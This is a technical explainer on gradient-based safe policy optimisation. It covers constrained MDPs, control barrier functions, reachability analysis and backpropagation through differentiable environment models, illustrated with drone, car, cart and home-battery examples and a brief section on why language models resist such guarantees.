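# Differentiable Environment Models and Gradient-Based Safe Policy Optimisation

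## Background: policies, environment models and safety constraints

Gradient-based safe policy optimisation trains the controller of a machine, such as a drone or a robot arm, to do its task well while staying within stated safety limits. It uses an environment model, a function that predicts the machine's next state from its current state and action. If that function is differentiable, the training program can use calculus to work out how a small change in each of the controller's adjustable numbers would affect task performance and safety, and then adjust all the numbers together. The approach draws on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trying actions and scoring the results, and on control theory, an older engineering discipline that uses equations to steer physical systems.

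### A drone among pillars

Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, trained a small four-rotor drone to cross a room without hitting pillars. The training room has four cylindrical pillars, each 0.7 m in radius and at least 1.4 m from its neighbours, and their layout changes between training rounds.

The state is the information the model needs to predict the next moment. For the drone, it consists of thirteen numbers describing position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. An action is four numbers: the total thrust of the rotors and the desired rate of rotation about each of three axes. The policy is the function that chooses the action. Here it is a neural network whose weights, written θ, are the policy's adjustable parameters. Its inputs are the drone's orientation and rate of rotation, the difference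 between its actual and desired velocity, and the size and relative position of every pillar.

The environment model can be written as

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. For the drone, $F$ is ordinary rigid-body mechanics: thrust accelerates the drone along its own vertical axis, gravity pulls it down, and its orientation turns at the commanded rate. Each application of $F$ moves the simulation forward by 0.03 seconds. Policy and model alternate, and 300 such steps make one rollout, or nine seconds of simulated flight. Where chance plays a part, the model gives a distribution over next states. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, handle this by giving $F$ a third input, $w_t$, which stands for a disturbance such as a gust of wind.

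A reward is a number given at each step that is higher when the task is going better. Control engineers often minimise a task cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed. The drone's task cost combines its velocity error, its rate of rotation and the abruptness of its commands. Only a separate safety cost accounts for pillars, and it rises as the drone gets close to a pillar or passes into one.

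### The constrained Markov decision process

Reward and safety are kept separate because subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the drone hits something, though simpler, does not rule out collisions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a collision penalty of 100 points, where the best policy may still include the collision if it brings in more reward elsewhere. If a shortcut through a pillar saves 120 points' worth of time, the best policy is to fly through the pillar. Somebody also has to guess how heavily to penalise crashes relative to speed, and the right penalty may change with the room. Writing a safety limit into a fixed penalty does not help because, as Tan and colleagues point out, this only shifts the objective by a constant and doesn't change the best policy.

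The usual remedy is the constrained Markov decision process. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, with no further influence from the past.) In the version that Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation*, use, the problem is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le b.$$

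Here $r$ is the reward, $c$ the safety cost, $T$ the number of steps in a rollout and $b$ the cost limit. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that varies between rollouts, such as the starting point, the layout of the pillars and any randomness in the model or the policy. A policy is feasible if it stays within the limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected reward. Reducing the cost further below the limit does not count towards the objective. A problem with several hazards has several costs, each with its own limit.

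Many papers instead use an infinite sum, in which a discount factor γ, slightly below one, shrinks each cost according to how late it occurs. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) presents the problem in this form. With γ at 0.99, a collision at the end of the drone's 300 steps counts for about a twentieth of the same collision at the start, which is hard to justify. Dai and colleagues observe that most benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning set limits on undiscounted totals over finite runs, while the standard deep-learning algorithms treat those limits as if they applied to discounted, infinite sums.

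### Three meanings of "safe"

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects several definitions of safety, from never entering a state that people have labelled unsafe to always being able to return to an earlier state. Most work on policy optimisation defines safety as a condition on the safety cost, but the strength of that condition varies widely.

The constrained Markov decision process above limits the *average total* cost. Suppose each step inside a pillar costs 1 and the limit is 2. A policy that avoids the pillars on nineteen flights out of twenty and spends 40 steps inside one on the twentieth has an average cost of 2, so it is feasible. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) likewise notes that, for a chemical process with a maximum temperature, the constraint gives a statistical assurance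 over many runs but does not forbid overheating in any particular run. A limit on the total suits harms that accumulate. In the drone examples of *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the battery reserve requirement applies to the whole mission, whereas collision avoidance applies to each state.

A low enough limit on the average total cost can still bound the risk on a single flight. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) show in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in a rollout is at most the expected total cost. A limit of 0.01 therefore keeps the share of flights that touch a pillar to 1% or less. The bound is conservative because a crash that lasts 40 steps adds 40 to the total cost.

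A stronger requirement limits the cost at *every step*: $c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi$ for all $t$, where ξ is the highest cost allowed at any step. This is the natural way to express "do not hit the pillar". Wachi and colleagues treat a weak and a strict version of this limit as separate problems. The weak version applies to the cost at each step averaged over rollouts, so a limit of 0.05 would still let one drone in twenty be inside a pillar at step 150. The strict version applies with probability one, so essentially no rollout may break it. They note that the strict version usually lowers the reward. They also show how to turn a total limit into a step limit by tracking the remaining budget and requiring that no step cost more than what is left. For example, a flight that has used 3 of its budget of 5 may use at most 2 on its next step.

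The most demanding meaning of safety is a guarantee for *every possible disturbance* within some stated range. Such a guarantee needs only a bound on the gusts, say wind of up to 3 m/s from any direction, whereas a guarantee "with probability one" still depends on an assumed distribution of them. It has to hold even for an unlucky series of gusts that all push the drone towards the nearest pillar, which random simulation would almost never produce. Robust control, a branch of control theory, provides such guarantees, though Brunke and colleagues describe it as largely confined to linear systems whose unmodelled part has a known bound. One technique they discuss plans with a simplified model and tightens the constraints to allow for the model's error. If a correcting controller can keep the real drone within 20 cm of the planned path in any wind within the bound, the planner can simply treat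 every pillar as 20 cm wider on every side. The guarantee no longer holds if the wind exceeds the bound.

Brunke and colleagues rank safety requirements in three levels: constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a given probability, and constraints that a method merely encourages. They put the limit on expected total cost in the lowest level, alongside the penalty. Although this limit is the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning, the ranking seems fair, because the drone can satisfy the limit and still crash once in twenty flights.

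### Perfect, learned and differentiable models

A perfect model is one assumed to match exactly the system on which the policy is trained. That system is usually a simulator, so a perfect model may still only approximate the physical system. For example, the drone equations of Tan and colleagues are a perfect model of the simulated drone, but they only approximate a real drone because they leave out air resistance and assume that the drone reaches its commanded rate of rotation within a single time step.

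A learned model is a function fitted to recorded data. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its problem with unknown true dynamics, but evaluates both the reward and the safety cost under them. A policy can therefore stay well below the cost limit in every rollout of the learned model and still exceed it on the real machine. Many practical models are only partly learned. Brunke and colleagues split the dynamics into a component based on prior knowledge and a remainder estimated from data. For a delivery drone, the remainder might be the effect of a parcel of unknown weight.

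A model's differentiability is separate from its accuracy. Some models can compute the next state from a state and an action but have no useful derivative. A program that contains the rules of chess is a perfect model of chess, but it can't be usefully differentiated because a move can't be changed slightly. A neural network fitted to flight data is easy to differentiate but wrong to some degree everywhere. The safety cost needs usable derivatives too. A cost of 1 inside a pillar and 0 outside has a derivative of zero on both sides of the surface, which doesn't indicate which way the drone should move to get away. Tan and colleagues instead use a smooth function of the distance to the nearest pillar. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) makes the general point that programmers have to design programs with derivatives in mind, since differentiating existing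 code as it stands is often not enough.

### Automatic differentiation and two kinds of gradient

Automatic differentiation computes the derivatives. Any numerical program is a sequence of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and sines, whose derivatives are known. Automatic differentiation follows that sequence as the program runs and combines the derivatives by the chain rule. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, work through the function $y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$. For the derivative with respect to $x_1$, the logarithm contributes 1/2, the product contributes 5 and the sine contributes 0, giving 5.5. The result is accurate to machine precision. Derivatives can also be estimated by changing each input slightly and rerunning the program, but this introduces rounding errors and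 takes at least one extra run per input, or a million extra rollouts for a policy with a million weights. The reverse form of automatic differentiation works backwards from the output and obtains the derivatives with respect to all the inputs in one pass, using a small multiple of the computation needed to run the program once. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, is a special case. Automatic differentiation can handle loops and branches, but the derivative reflects only the operations that ran, so if the program took the "no collision" branch, the derivative contains no information about the collision branch.

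To compute a first-order gradient, the training program applies this technique to a whole rollout, including the model. A zeroth-order gradient uses only sampled outcomes. The program tries randomly varied actions, records the total reward or cost of each rollout, and makes the actions that did better more likely. This works with any model that can be run, but the estimates tend to be noisy. Blondel and Roulet warn that optimisation without derivatives works only for small problems, with fewer than ten dimensions or so. Their warning applies only partly here, because the common zeroth-order methods avoid differentiating the model but still differentiate the policy network.

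### Safety during training and safety afterwards

A policy performs badly at the start of training, including at avoiding pillars. Whether that matters depends on where the training takes place. Kushwaha and Biron write that most real-world applications require safety during training as well, and give drones in unknown surroundings and machines near people as examples. Brunke and colleagues also cite the cost of broken hardware. Tan and colleagues, however, need only the final policy to be safe, because they train entirely in simulation, where a crash has no physical consequence.

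These positions are compatible because they concern different machines. The drone training used 256 simulated drones at a time over 20,000 rounds. At one nine-second rollout per drone per round, that comes to about a year and a half of flying, presumably with many crashes into pillars, which nobody would attempt with real aircraft. The important test is how the finished policy flies. *Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (2026) reports that a policy trained through a differentiable simulator flew through a real forest with roughly one obstacle per square metre.

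The distinction also affects the choice of algorithm. Wachi and colleagues sort existing methods into those that aim for the required safety only once training has converged and those that try to guarantee it throughout training. The stronger guarantee is worthwhile when the policy learns on the physical system. It can also be necessary with a learned model if the half-trained policy flies a real drone to collect the model's training data, because the drone then carries out the policy's mistakes.

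## Deciding whether a model-based safe control method can be applied

To apply these methods, an engineer needs a simulator and needs to know how wrong it can be, how to write the danger as a formula, and whether the machine can get into states where an accident is already unavoidable. Whether the simulator provides derivatives is the last thing to check, because they matter more for training the policy than for keeping it safe.

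### Can the next state be predicted?

The controller has to measure the current state before any model can predict the next one. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) survey methods that guarantee safety during and after training, and they assume that sensors reveal the whole state with a bounded error. Tan and colleagues make a similar assumption for their drone. On the real drone, a motion-capture system and onboard sensors supplied the vehicle's state. The pillars' positions were known in advance, and Tan and colleagues leave the harder problem of finding them with a camera to future work.

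The model may be inexact as long as its error has a known bound. Krasowski and colleagues require a *conformant* model, whose predictions cover everything the real system might do, including the effects of random disturbances and of whatever the engineer doesn't know about the machine. Suppose a model puts the drone 2 m from a pillar after the next step, with an error of up to 5 cm. The conformant prediction is the whole range from 1.95 to 2.05 m, and every point in it has to be safe. The model can be quite crude, because an engineer can replace complicated dynamics with simple ones, treat the difference as a disturbance, and check that the simple model covers the recorded behaviour of the real system. The recordings need to include the conditions the system will face, since data from calm weather is little evidence of how a drone will behave in a storm.

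Krasowski and colleagues conclude that provably safe reinforcement learning cannot be applied without a conformant model. If the error is unbounded, as with normally distributed noise, probabilistic methods can still be used, but they occasionally allow an unsafe action.

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, study how little a controller can know about a system and still keep it safe. They separate the drift, which is what the system does by itself, from the effect of the action. They prove that if the drift is unknown and the controller has information only from the present instant, no policy can rule out violations, even when the effect of every action is known exactly. For example, if a boat is at the edge of a permitted zone in an unknown current, then whatever thrust the controller chooses, some current would carry the boat out.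 A very short record of recent motion solves this problem because it reveals the drift, and Ray and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such a record. But their algorithm assumes that the actions can push every state variable directly. The drone has thirteen state variables and only four action inputs, so the algorithm doesn't apply and the drone still needs a model.

### Can the safety requirement be written as a function?

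A program must be able to compute from the state and action whether a situation is safe, and preferably by what margin. For the drone, Tan and colleagues use the signed clearance to the nearest pillar, which is positive outside the pillar, zero at its surface and negative inside. Gu and colleagues would class this as an explicit constraint because it has a closed-form expression that a program can check numerically. An implicit constraint has no such expression, and their example is the probability that the agent will crash into an unsafe area, which usually has to be estimated.

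The state also has to contain everything the requirement refers to. If a motor may not stay above 80 °C for more than ten seconds, the state must include the motor's temperature and a timer. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers often extend the state in this way.

Some requirements are impossible to meet because other people can break them. For example, no controller can stop another driver from hitting a parked car. Krasowski and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to weaken the requirement so that unavoidable violations caused by others do not count. For self-driving cars, this can mean proving that the car obeys traffic law rather than that nobody will be hurt.

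### Does every permitted starting state have a safe continuation?

A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{10^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 \text{ m}$$

to stop, where $v$ is its speed and $b$ its braking rate. At 8 m from a wall it hasn't crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. Even under full braking it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s. A safety check that looks only at whether the car is touching the wall would raise no alarm until the impact.

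Legged robots have the same problem in a less obvious form, and no simple braking formula applies when they stumble. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) observe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* that a slight scuff of the foot may cause no immediate violation but lead to an unrecoverable state several steps later.

Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the condition formally, for a whole sequence of actions. A program can check it one step at a time. Let $S$ be the set of safe states and $R(s,a)$ the set of all states that may follow when the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$. The condition is then

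$$\text{for every } s \in S \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } R(s,a) \subseteq S.$$

Every safe state must have at least one action that leads only to safe states. The next state then also has such an action, so the system can stay safe for as long as it runs.

The set "not touching the wall" fails this test because it includes the car at 8 m, so we shrink the set until it passes. The states with $d \ge v^2/10$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall, pass because the car can always stay among them by braking. Control theorists call such a set control invariant, or robustly control invariant if the controller can stay inside it under every permitted disturbance. Allowing for disturbances makes the set smaller. If a wet road might reduce the braking rate to 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop, and starting at 12 m is no longer acceptable.

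If the task includes starting states outside the invariant set, the engineer has to change the starting states, the speed limit or the brakes, because a better algorithm won't help.

### Safe action sets

Once the safe states are settled, the safe action set follows. Walter and colleagues define it, in the symbols used above, as

$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a \in A : R(s,a) \subseteq S\},$$

where $A$ contains all the actions that the machine can carry out. An action belongs to the set if every state that might follow is safe.

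Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall at 10 m/s on a dry road, and its controller chooses a new acceleration every half second. After half a second at acceleration $a$, the car is $7 - 0.125a$ m from the wall and moving at $10 + 0.5a$ m/s. The new distance is at least the new stopping distance only if $a \le -2.85$ m/s², so the safe action set runs from full braking at 5 m/s² down to braking at 2.85 m/s². At the same speed, the set contains only full braking when the car is 10 m from the wall, and it is empty at any shorter distance.

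The exact set of safe actions is often too hard to compute for a real machine. Krasowski and colleagues therefore distinguish the set of all safe actions from the smaller set that a program can verify. Verification may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one. If the verified set is much too small, the machine acts too cautiously or has no useful action available. A safety filter uses the verified set to correct the policy's actions before the machine carries them out.

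### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes which states a system can reach, given its dynamics, its available actions and the range of possible disturbances.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backwards from failure. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes its result as a value function whose sign classifies every state: zero or above where the controller can still avoid failure, negative where it cannot. In discrete time, the calculation repeats

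$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\; \max_a \min_w V\big(F(s,a,w)\big)\right\}$$

until the values settle. Here $\ell(s)$ is the present clearance, $F$ the environment model and $w$ the disturbance. The controller picks the best action, the disturbance does its worst, and $V$ records the smallest clearance along the way. For the car approaching the wall on a dry road, $V = d - v^2/10$. It equals 2 at a distance of 12 m and −2 at 8 m.

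The method can handle unsafe regions of almost any shape. Its weakness is the amount of computation needed to find $V$, which normally requires a grid over the whole state space. With 100 grid points per variable, four state variables need 100 million points, and the drone's thirteen would need 10²⁶. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four state dimensions. However, *Comparison between safety methods control barrier function vs. reachability analysis* (2021) cites a ten-dimensional drone model that researchers made tractable by splitting it into smaller systems, which works only if the dynamics have a structure that allows the split.

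Set-based reachability works forwards from the current state and an action, enclosing all possible next states in a simple shape such as a box or a zonotope (a symmetric, many-sided generalisation of a box). If the shape fits inside the safe set, the action is safe. Krasowski and colleagues report that, for most shapes, computation time grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. However, the method can't represent arbitrary non-convex regions, and a loose enclosure rules out many safe actions. A one-step check also needs a control invariant set to test against. Otherwise, the program has to follow the reachable states until they enter one.

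### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ measures the margin of safety. It is zero or positive on the safe set and negative elsewhere. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, give the discrete-time condition, which in the notation used here is

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\, h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1.$$

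The constant κ is the largest fraction of the margin that one step may use. If the system starts with $h \ge 0$ and every action satisfies the condition, $h$ never becomes negative.

The car's function $h = d - v^2/10$ gives a margin of 2 m at a distance of 12 m. With κ = 1, the car may use all of this margin in the next step, but it still has to brake at 2.85 m/s² or more, as before. With κ = 0.5, it must keep at least 1 m of the margin, which requires braking at 3.89 m/s² or more. A smaller κ therefore makes the car brake harder at this point and keep a larger margin.

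Choosing $h$ is the difficult part. For $h$ to be valid, an admissible action must exist in every state where $h$ is zero or positive, so $h$ must account for whether the system can remain safe from that state onward. Setting $h = d$ doesn't meet this requirement. Starting 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the car can satisfy the condition with κ = 1 for two half-second steps of full braking, but no action satisfies it at the third step. Krasowski and colleagues warn that valid functions are hard to find, especially among moving obstacles, and that the effort to construct one can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

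Barrier functions are most convenient for control-affine dynamics, in which the effect of the action is linear:

$$\dot{s} = m(s) + b(s)\,a.$$

The function $m$ is the drift, and $b$ describes how strongly each action affects the state. In continuous time, the barrier condition is then a linear inequality in $a$, so finding the safe action closest to the policy's choice is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. Many robots have dynamics of this form, including wheeled carts, robot arms and drones. The method can still be used with other dynamics, but it is usually slower.

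Model error weakens the guarantee, because a predicted margin of 10 cm does not ensure safety if the prediction may be off by 20 cm. Zhou and colleagues, who learn part of the dynamics from data, subtract an allowance from the predicted margin, calculated from past prediction errors. Their guarantee therefore holds only with a chosen probability.

### Are actions continuous, and are derivatives available?

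None of these safety checks requires a differentiable environment model in principle. A program could test a hundred braking rates one by one and keep those that pass. Krasowski and colleagues describe provably safe methods for small grid worlds, where an agent moves from square to square and derivatives have no meaning. They also tested five standard learning algorithms, none of which differentiates the environment model, on a simulated pendulum and a simplified drone. The algorithms continued to violate the limits after training had converged when they ran without safety checks, but committed no violations with checks based on a control invariant set.

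The main reason to want a differentiable model is to train the policy efficiently, though derivatives also reduce the computation needed for some checks. Continuous-time barrier functions use the slope of $h$, and set-based methods often replace the model with a linear approximation. Dai and colleagues compared their first-order training method with four established algorithms that estimate gradients from samples, on four simulated robot tasks. Depending on the task, their method needed 8% to 65% fewer simulated steps than the fastest of the four to reach a good policy within the cost limit, though savings at the lower end would hardly justify rewriting a simulator.

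First-order training also requires continuous actions, such as thrust or braking force, rather than discrete ones, such as a choice of gear. Training through a safety filter has the same requirement because, as Walter and colleagues point out, differentiable maps from unsafe to safe actions exist only for continuous actions. Even where derivatives exist, they can be misleading, particularly when objects collide.

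### What each family of methods needs

The table lists the requirements of each method. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. It guarantees safety only if each plan ends in a control invariant set. The entries for barrier functions, predictive control and the two kinds of reachability analysis largely follow Krasowski and colleagues.

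| Method family | One-step predictor | Dynamics linear in the action | Derivatives of the model | Error bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training from sampled outcomes | No, only something to practise on | No | No | No, but no guarantee either |
| Constrained training with first-order gradients | Yes | No | Yes | No, but no guarantee either |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Yes | No | No | Yes |
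| Set-based reachability | Yes | No | Sometimes, for a linear approximation | Yes |
| Control barrier functions | Yes | Usually, for speed | Only of $h$ in discrete time, if at all | Yes, unless the model is perfect |
| Model predictive control | Yes, applied repeatedly | No, though fast systems often need a linear model | Usually, for the planning software | Yes, unless the model is perfect |
| First-order training through a safety filter | Yes | Often, in the model used for checking | Yes, and of the filter | Yes |

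Enforcing the safety of each action therefore requires a predictor with bounded error. Without one, the approach in the top row is the fallback. Krasowski and colleagues consider it promising where unsafe actions do no major damage, because the agent learns about safety from experience, including by violating the limits.

As a middle option, Ju and colleagues train a neural network on past rollouts to predict whether a legged robot will stay upright over a fixed number of future steps. One version of their filter works without an explicit dynamics model. This addresses delayed failures, but the prediction is still a statistical estimate. Predictors with longer horizons catch more of these failures but are harder to train and can make the robot too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

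### A drone among known pillars

Tan and colleagues' drone is nearly ideal for first-order training. Its simulated dynamics are smooth and involve no contact, its actions are continuous, and the distance to each pillar is a simple function of the drone's position. Thrust and commanded rotation also enter the equations linearly, which suits barrier functions.

A safe continuation is easy to find at the start of a flight. Training flights start at least 1 m from any pillar and at no more than 0.2 m/s, so even a gentle deceleration of 1 m/s² stops the drone within 2 cm. Later in the flight, the drone has the same problem as the car. Thrust changes its velocity before its position, so clearance alone isn't a valid barrier function.

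Tan and colleagues don't compute an invariant set or a bound on the model's error, and they don't need either to train a good policy in simulation. A guarantee for every flight would require both, and a limit on the wind.

### A household battery with noisy demand

Walter and colleagues tested a home energy system with a battery and a heat pump. The state is the battery's charge, the indoor temperature and the temperature of the water returning from the floor heating. The policy sets the power of the battery and the heat pump to keep the electricity bill low and the rooms comfortable. The charge must stay between 0 and 10 units and the indoor temperature between 18 and 24 °C.

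Safety is easy to enforce in this problem because the dynamics are linear, the limits are simple ranges, and the main disturbance to the state is the outdoor temperature, which can be bounded using recorded data. The household's other electricity demand is unpredictable, but it affects the bill, not the charge and temperature limits. Walter and colleagues treated a state as safe only if the controls could bring the system back within its limits in one time step.

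The same energy system was the hardest of Walter and colleagues' three tests for first-order training. They compared short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), which differentiates through short stretches of a rollout, with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard zeroth-order method. Without a safety filter, SHAC did better than PPO at balancing a pendulum and a drone. On the energy system, its average return was −114,164, against −2,739 for PPO (closer to zero is better). These averages exclude runs that failed to converge, one in ten for SHAC and two in ten for PPO. They attribute SHAC's poor result to the noise, which probably spoils the gradients and the learned estimate of future reward.

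Safety filters changed the scores greatly. One filter raised SHAC's score to −8,793 and lowered PPO's to −339,006, but soft actor-critic, another zeroth-order method, scored −1,843 with the same filter. With either of the two basic filters, a zeroth-order method scored best. For a system like this, it makes sense to use the model to compute safe actions but train the policy from sampled outcomes, even though the model is differentiable.

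### A language model talking to people

A language model that answers people's messages fails nearly all of these tests. While it writes a reply, the next state is perfectly predictable, because it is the text so far plus one more word or word fragment. But the person's response to the reply depends on their beliefs, mood and circumstances, most of which the system can't observe, and no equation of motion describes it. A disturbance bound that covers anything a person might say or do is too wide to rule out harm, and somebody will eventually exceed a narrower one.

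Harm can't be calculated with a formula the way distance from a pillar can, since the same instructions may help one reader and endanger another. A program can learn from people's ratings of replies, but Krasowski and colleagues consider this error-prone for safety rules that are conditional or rarely apply, as many of the rules that matter in conversation are. There is also no obvious equivalent of stopping distance. Ending the conversation is always possible, but it may harm a person in distress.

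Words are also discrete, so a small change to an action has no direct meaning. An engineer could approximate the choice of words with continuous quantities and train a second neural network to imitate users. The result would be differentiable, but nobody knows how to bound the errors of such a learned model of people. A perfect differentiable model would have to reproduce exactly how each person responds.

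Constrained training from sampled outcomes is still possible, but it lacks the guarantees that a bounded model can provide. Dai and colleagues tested their method only on simulated control tasks, and they mention the safety alignment of language models only as a planned extension.

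## Computing how a policy change affects performance and safety

The training program finds how a policy parameter affects total reward and total safety cost by applying the chain rule to a single rollout.

### Following a parameter change forwards

A parameter affects a rollout by two routes. It changes the action that the policy chooses in a given state, and it changes the state itself, because the earlier actions were different too. Let $a_t = \pi_\theta(s_t)$ be the policy. Deng (2026), in *Backpropagating Through Simulation*, and You, Liu and Abraham (2025), in *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, start from the same pair of equations, which in the notation used here are

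$$\frac{da_t}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s_t)}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s_t)}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta}, \qquad \frac{ds_{t+1}}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_t}\frac{da_t}{d\theta}.$$

The starting state doesn't depend on θ, so the program starts with $ds_0/d\theta = 0$ and then alternates between the two equations. The terms $\partial F/\partial s_t$ and $\partial F/\partial a_t$ are Jacobians, matrices that give the rate of change of each component of the next state with respect to each component of the current state or action. For the drone, $\partial F/\partial s_t$ is $13 \times 13$ and $\partial F/\partial a_t$ is $13 \times 4$.

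If $R$ is the total reward and $C$ the total safety cost, their derivatives are

$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = \sum_{t}\left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial r}{\partial a_t}\frac{da_t}{d\theta}\right), \qquad \frac{dC}{d\theta} = \sum_{t}\left(\frac{\partial c}{\partial s_t}\frac{ds_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial c}{\partial a_t}\frac{da_t}{d\theta}\right).$$

Both sums use the same state and action derivatives, so the safety gradient costs little extra once the program has those.

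Many policies explore by adding random noise to their actions. The program treats the noise as a fixed number that doesn't depend on θ, so the action remains differentiable.

### A two-step example

A cart stands 2 m from a target. Its position is $x$, its commanded speed is $u$, and each step lasts half a second:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5\,u(t), \qquad u(t) = \theta\,(2 - x(t)), \qquad x(0) = 0.$$

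The single parameter θ sets the cart's speed per metre of remaining distance. With θ = 0.5, the first speed is $u(0) = 1$, which takes the cart to $x(1) = 0.5$. The next speed is $u(1) = 0.75$, and the cart ends at $x(2) = 0.875$.

Now the derivatives. At the start, only the direct route exists, so $du(0)/d\theta = 2$ and

$$\frac{dx(1)}{d\theta} = 0.5 \times 2 = 1.$$

At the next step, a larger θ makes the cart drive faster for a given distance, but the cart is also already closer to the target, which slows it down. The two effects are 1.5 and −0.5, so $du(1)/d\theta = 1$ and

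$$\frac{dx(2)}{d\theta} = 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5.$$

We can check the example by hand by substituting the first step into the second, which gives $x(2) = 2\theta - \theta^2/2$. The derivative is $2 - \theta$, which equals 1.5 at $\theta = 0.5$.

Suppose the reward is $R = -(2 - x(2))^2$, so that the cart should end near the target, and the safety cost is $C = u(0)^2 + u(1)^2$, because the energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed. Then

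$$\frac{dR}{d\theta} = 2 \times 1.125 \times 1.5 = 3.375, \qquad \frac{dC}{d\theta} = 2 \times 1 \times 2 + 2 \times 0.75 \times 1 = 5.5.$$

Raising θ improves the reward and makes the cart more dangerous. The training program can estimate both effects before it changes θ.

### The backward pass

The forward recursion becomes expensive when the policy is a neural network, because it carries the derivative of every state variable with respect to every parameter. For the drone and a policy with 100,000 weights, that is 1.3 million numbers at each step. Working backwards from the end of the rollout avoids this. Let $p_t$ be the effect of a small change in the state at step $t$ on all the reward still to come, and $q_t$ the effect of a small change in the action. Then

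$$q_t = \frac{\partial r}{\partial a_t} + p_{t+1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_t}, \qquad p_t = \frac{\partial r}{\partial s_t} + p_{t+1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_t} + q_t\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s_t)}{\partial s_t}, \qquad \frac{dR}{d\theta} = \sum_t q_t\,\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s_t)}{\partial \theta}.$$

For the drone, $p_t$ has 13 components however large the network is.

In the cart example, the reward depends only on the final position, so the pass starts from $p_2 = 2 \times 1.125 = 2.25$. This gives $q_1 = 1.125$, then $p_1 = 2.25 - 0.5 \times 1.125 = 1.6875$, and $q_0 = 0.84375$. The derivative of the policy with respect to θ is the remaining distance, which is 2 m at the first step and 1.5 m at the second, so the gradient is $0.84375 \times 2 + 1.125 \times 1.5 = 3.375$, as before.

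The safety cost needs its own backward pass through the same rollout. It starts from $p_2 = 0$ and gives $q_1 = 1.5$, $p_1 = -0.75$ and $q_0 = 1.625$. Extra speed at the first step directly adds to the cost at a rate of 2, but $q_0$ is only 1.625 because the cart also travels further and so drives more slowly at the next step. The gradient is $1.625 \times 2 + 1.5 \times 1.5 = 5.5$. A problem with five kinds of hazard, each with its own limit, needs five such passes, plus one for the reward.

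Applied to a whole rollout, this procedure is backpropagation through time (BPTT).

### Estimating the same gradient from samples

A zeroth-order method has to find these numbers without the Jacobians of $F$. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, compare the two approaches for policies that add normally distributed noise $w_t$, with standard deviation σ, to each action. Over $N$ rollouts, the zeroth-order and first-order estimates are

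$$\hat g_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R_i - b}{\sigma^2}\sum_{t}\left(\frac{\partial \pi_\theta(s_t^i)}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} w_t^i, \qquad \hat g_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{dR_i}{d\theta}.$$

The baseline $b$ is the reward of a rollout without noise. If a rollout's reward exceeds $b$, $\hat g_0$ shifts the parameters so that the policy's actions move in the direction of that rollout's noise. For other kinds of randomness, the derivative of the log-probability of each chosen action replaces the noise terms, as in the form Walter and colleagues give. Replacing $R_i$ with the total safety cost $C_i$ gives the safety gradient.

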